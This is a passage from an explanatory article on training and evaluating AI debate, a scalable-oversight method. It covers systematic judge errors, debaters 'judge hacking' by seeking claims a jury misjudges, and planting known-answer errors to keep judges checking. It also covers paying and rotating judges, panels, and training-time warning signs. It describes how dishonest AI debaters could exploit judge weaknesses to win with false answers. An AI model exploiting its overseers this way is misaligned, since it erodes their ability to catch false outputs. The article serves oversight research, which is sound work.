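Their results are more reassuring about the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. They matched solvers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver about 40%, with no clear sign of a cycle. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so this comparison might miss a skill the critic lost slowly.

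### When people are consistently wrong

Training and checking an AI judge still requires human verdicts, and some human errors are consistent. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, considered this problem in a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute. He treats debate as a shortcut for a procedure, M, that breaks a hard question into smaller ones and puts the smallest to a human, H. Running M in full would take too long, so the debaters direct attention to the steps they dispute.

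M has to reach safe conclusions despite H's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, M can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. If H always gets a particular question wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through different questions. UK AISI considers this a lot to ask, so it looks for a protocol that is safe under the simpler assumption that H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which.

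In the proposed protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob can replace some of H's answers with his own, but his rule for choosing which ones to replace can cover at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. For example, if her case for the safety of a bridge depends on one judgement about a weld, Bob can replace that judgement and win. If load tests and design calculations also each support her case independently, his rule has to cover all three kinds of question without exceeding ε.

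A commenter objected that Bob's allowance might be too generous on narrow questions. The human judgements relevant to this bridge could be a tiny fraction of all the judgements people might be asked to make, so Bob could replace every relevant one and defeat a true claim.

The fraction of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet. If these make up 0.5% of ordinary questions, people could get all of them wrong and still be wrong on less than 1% overall. Researchers can record which questions the debaters raise, but they still have to assume something about how often people get those wrong. UK AISI suggests estimating this, where possible, by having larger teams of experts spend more time on the same questions.

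Habituation also causes difficulty because the fraction of false claims can change during training. If 1% of the claims put to a judge are false, a judge who approves everything is wrong only 1% of the time. If the debaters exploit this and 10% of their claims become false, the same judge makes ten times as many errors. An estimate made at the start of training would then be badly out of date.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, a jury might reduce the risk if its members have different weaknesses, but enlarging a jury whose members share a bias doesn't help. The jury also has to be reliable on the claims a debater could seek out, which may be much harder to judge than average ones.

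As a rough calculation, suppose each judge is reliably wrong about 10% of claims, and the judges' weaknesses are unrelated. A majority of three is then wrong about only 2.8% of claims on average, but a debater that can try 100 unrelated claims still has a 94% chance of finding at least one that the jury gets wrong. Majority votes helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used fixed statements and so couldn't test this.

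### Planting errors with known answers

If people stop checking because errors are rare, the trainer can add more errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they noticed. Wolfe et al. (2007) gave the idea some support in the laboratory, finding that short periods of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting targets when they became rare again. Planted cases have to be reasonably common, though. In the screening study described earlier, the cancers were planted but rare, and radiologists often missed them.

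In debate training, the trainer would plant whole debates about questions with known answers. Suppose these make up a fifth of all debates, and the first answer is false in half of them. If 99% of the first answers in the other debates are right, the first answer is right in

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 89%

of debates overall. This is just low enough for arguments that are right 90% of the time to overturn the judge's prior. A judge who can't recognise the planted debates therefore starts listening to the arguments again, and the training signal rises from zero to 0.8.

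The planted debates take up a fifth of the judge's time. The judge will also wrongly reject about 10% of the good answers in the genuine debates, all of which it would otherwise have accepted. Training can still work despite these mistakes because false answers now lose far more often than true ones.

This works only if planted errors resemble real ones, and there is reason to doubt that. The easiest way to produce them is to tell a model to answer wrongly. When Kenton and colleagues did this, the model at first made inexplicable leaps, gave answers that its working didn't support, and sometimes even mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. A judge can catch mistakes like these and still miss those of a model that is trying to answer correctly. In the 2024 experiments, too, AI judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers that the consultant would have chosen than wrong answers in general.

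Genuine mistakes by the current debaters, on questions whose answers the trainer knows, would be more realistic. But the debaters make fewer mistakes as they improve, so the trainer has to generate many answers to find enough of them. Questions with known answers may also differ from those that need debate, and a judge who learns to tell them apart can read the debates with known answers carefully and skim the rest.

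### Pay, rotation and panels

Planted debates also make it cheaper to pay judges for accuracy. In the earlier example, a bonus for every correct verdict had to be 111 times the cost of checking when 1% of answers were bad. Suppose the trainer instead pays only for correct verdicts on the planted debates. A judge who reads them gets 90% right, and one who always approves the first answer gets 50%. Reading is worthwhile if the bonus is more than

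1 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 12.5

times the cost of reading a debate, however good the system has become. Half of the planted debates need true first answers because, if the trainer paid only for catching false ones, a judge could earn every bonus by rejecting everything.

Paying judges makes them try harder, but it may not improve their judgement. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, checking made people more confident in wrong answers, even when they earned money for correct ones. Attentive judges would still make some mistakes in debates. Khan and colleagues attribute most wrong verdicts to the debater with the right answer performing poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Nine percent of the debates with wrong verdicts were hard to follow even for an attentive judge.

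Judges may also need to know what to pay attention to. Liu and colleagues analysed how 194 of their participants explained their verdicts in debates where one side used a manipulative technique. Those who mentioned a bias still sided with the manipulative debater 62% of the time, about as often as those who noticed nothing wrong (64%), compared with 47% for those who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning. Only 13 people mentioned a bias and 19 a flaw, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, telling judges to look for bad reasoning may work better than warning them about manipulation in general.

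Another option is to replace judges before they get used to good answers. Carro and colleagues took this to the limit by having each person judge only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect the verdict. But then judges never gain experience. Replacing them less often still means spending time on training. If training takes as long as judging 20 debates, and each judge leaves after judging 80, training takes up a fifth of their paid time. Replacing judges also doesn't help if the new ones already know the system's reputation. A new judge who hears that 99% of its answers are right has the same prior as one who learned it from experience.

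Judging in a panel can give each judge less reason to read the debate. Suppose three judges vote, each is right 90% of the time after reading, and all receive a bonus if the majority is right. One judge's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens in 18% of debates. The trainer can avoid this by basing each judge's bonus on their own verdict, but still has to pay three people to read one debate.

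Panels of AI judges are cheaper. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that when a panel averages its members' scores, one faulty judge can distort the result without limit, while a more robust average can tolerate faults in up to half the panel. But if scores run from 0 to 1, one faulty judge in a panel of five can move the average by at most 0.2. Robust averaging helps more against an isolated faulty judge than against habituation, because human judges who have all seen the same run of good answers may all stop reading.

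### Warning signs during training

The first debater's win rate is hard to interpret by itself because it rises both when answers improve and when the judge stops checking them. An audit can help separate these causes. Suppose experts carefully check a random sample and find that 90% of first answers are right, but the first debater wins 97% of debates. Even if it wins every debate in which its answer is true, it must also win 70% of those in which its answer is false, so the training signal can't be higher than 0.3.

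A win rate well below the share of right answers suggests the opposite problem, a critic that has learned to discredit good answers. The win rate can also stay steady while both debaters improve or learn new tricks at the same pace. Matching current debaters against older ones, as DeepMind did, can reveal these changes.

A trainer can also measure how much each statement changes the judge's confidence in the first answer. If an objection lowers confidence by 30 percentage points when the answer is false and by five when it is true, the objection is helping the judge. If it lowers confidence by 30 points in both cases, the judge is responding to something other than the truth. If confidence doesn't change in either case, the judge may have stopped reading.

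Some statements will make little difference even to a careful judge. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of their debates came from the critic's opening position, while later rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. With an AI judge, the trainer can measure a statement's effect by running the same debate with and without it. With human judges, it is better to show different people shorter and longer versions of the debate, because asking for a probability after every statement may make them more attentive than usual.

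Reading time can show that a judge hasn't read a debate, but it can't confirm that they have. The debates by Carro and colleagues had six statements of up to 100 words each. At 250 words a minute, a full-length debate would take almost two and a half minutes to read, so a verdict after 20 seconds is suspicious. A gradual fall in reading time is more ambiguous, because debaters may be learning to argue more clearly. The length of an AI judge's replies is ambiguous too. DeepMind's weakened judge wrote less as training went on in every format, but when the solver could reply to the critic, the judge still concentrated on the mathematical details.

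The share of planted errors that judges catch is the most direct measure of the four. In the earlier example, with real errors at a rate of 1%, the estimate needed about 8,000 judgements. If a tenth of all debates have a planted false answer, it needs only about 800, which makes it practical to repeat the measurement throughout training.

The trainer should still compare the judges' catch rate on planted errors with an occasional expert audit of real answers. If judges catch 90% of the planted errors but only 40% of the errors found in the audit, the planted errors are too easy or the judges have learned to recognise them. This comparison isn't possible on questions that even experts can't settle, and there a high catch rate on planted errors shows only that the judges are still reading.
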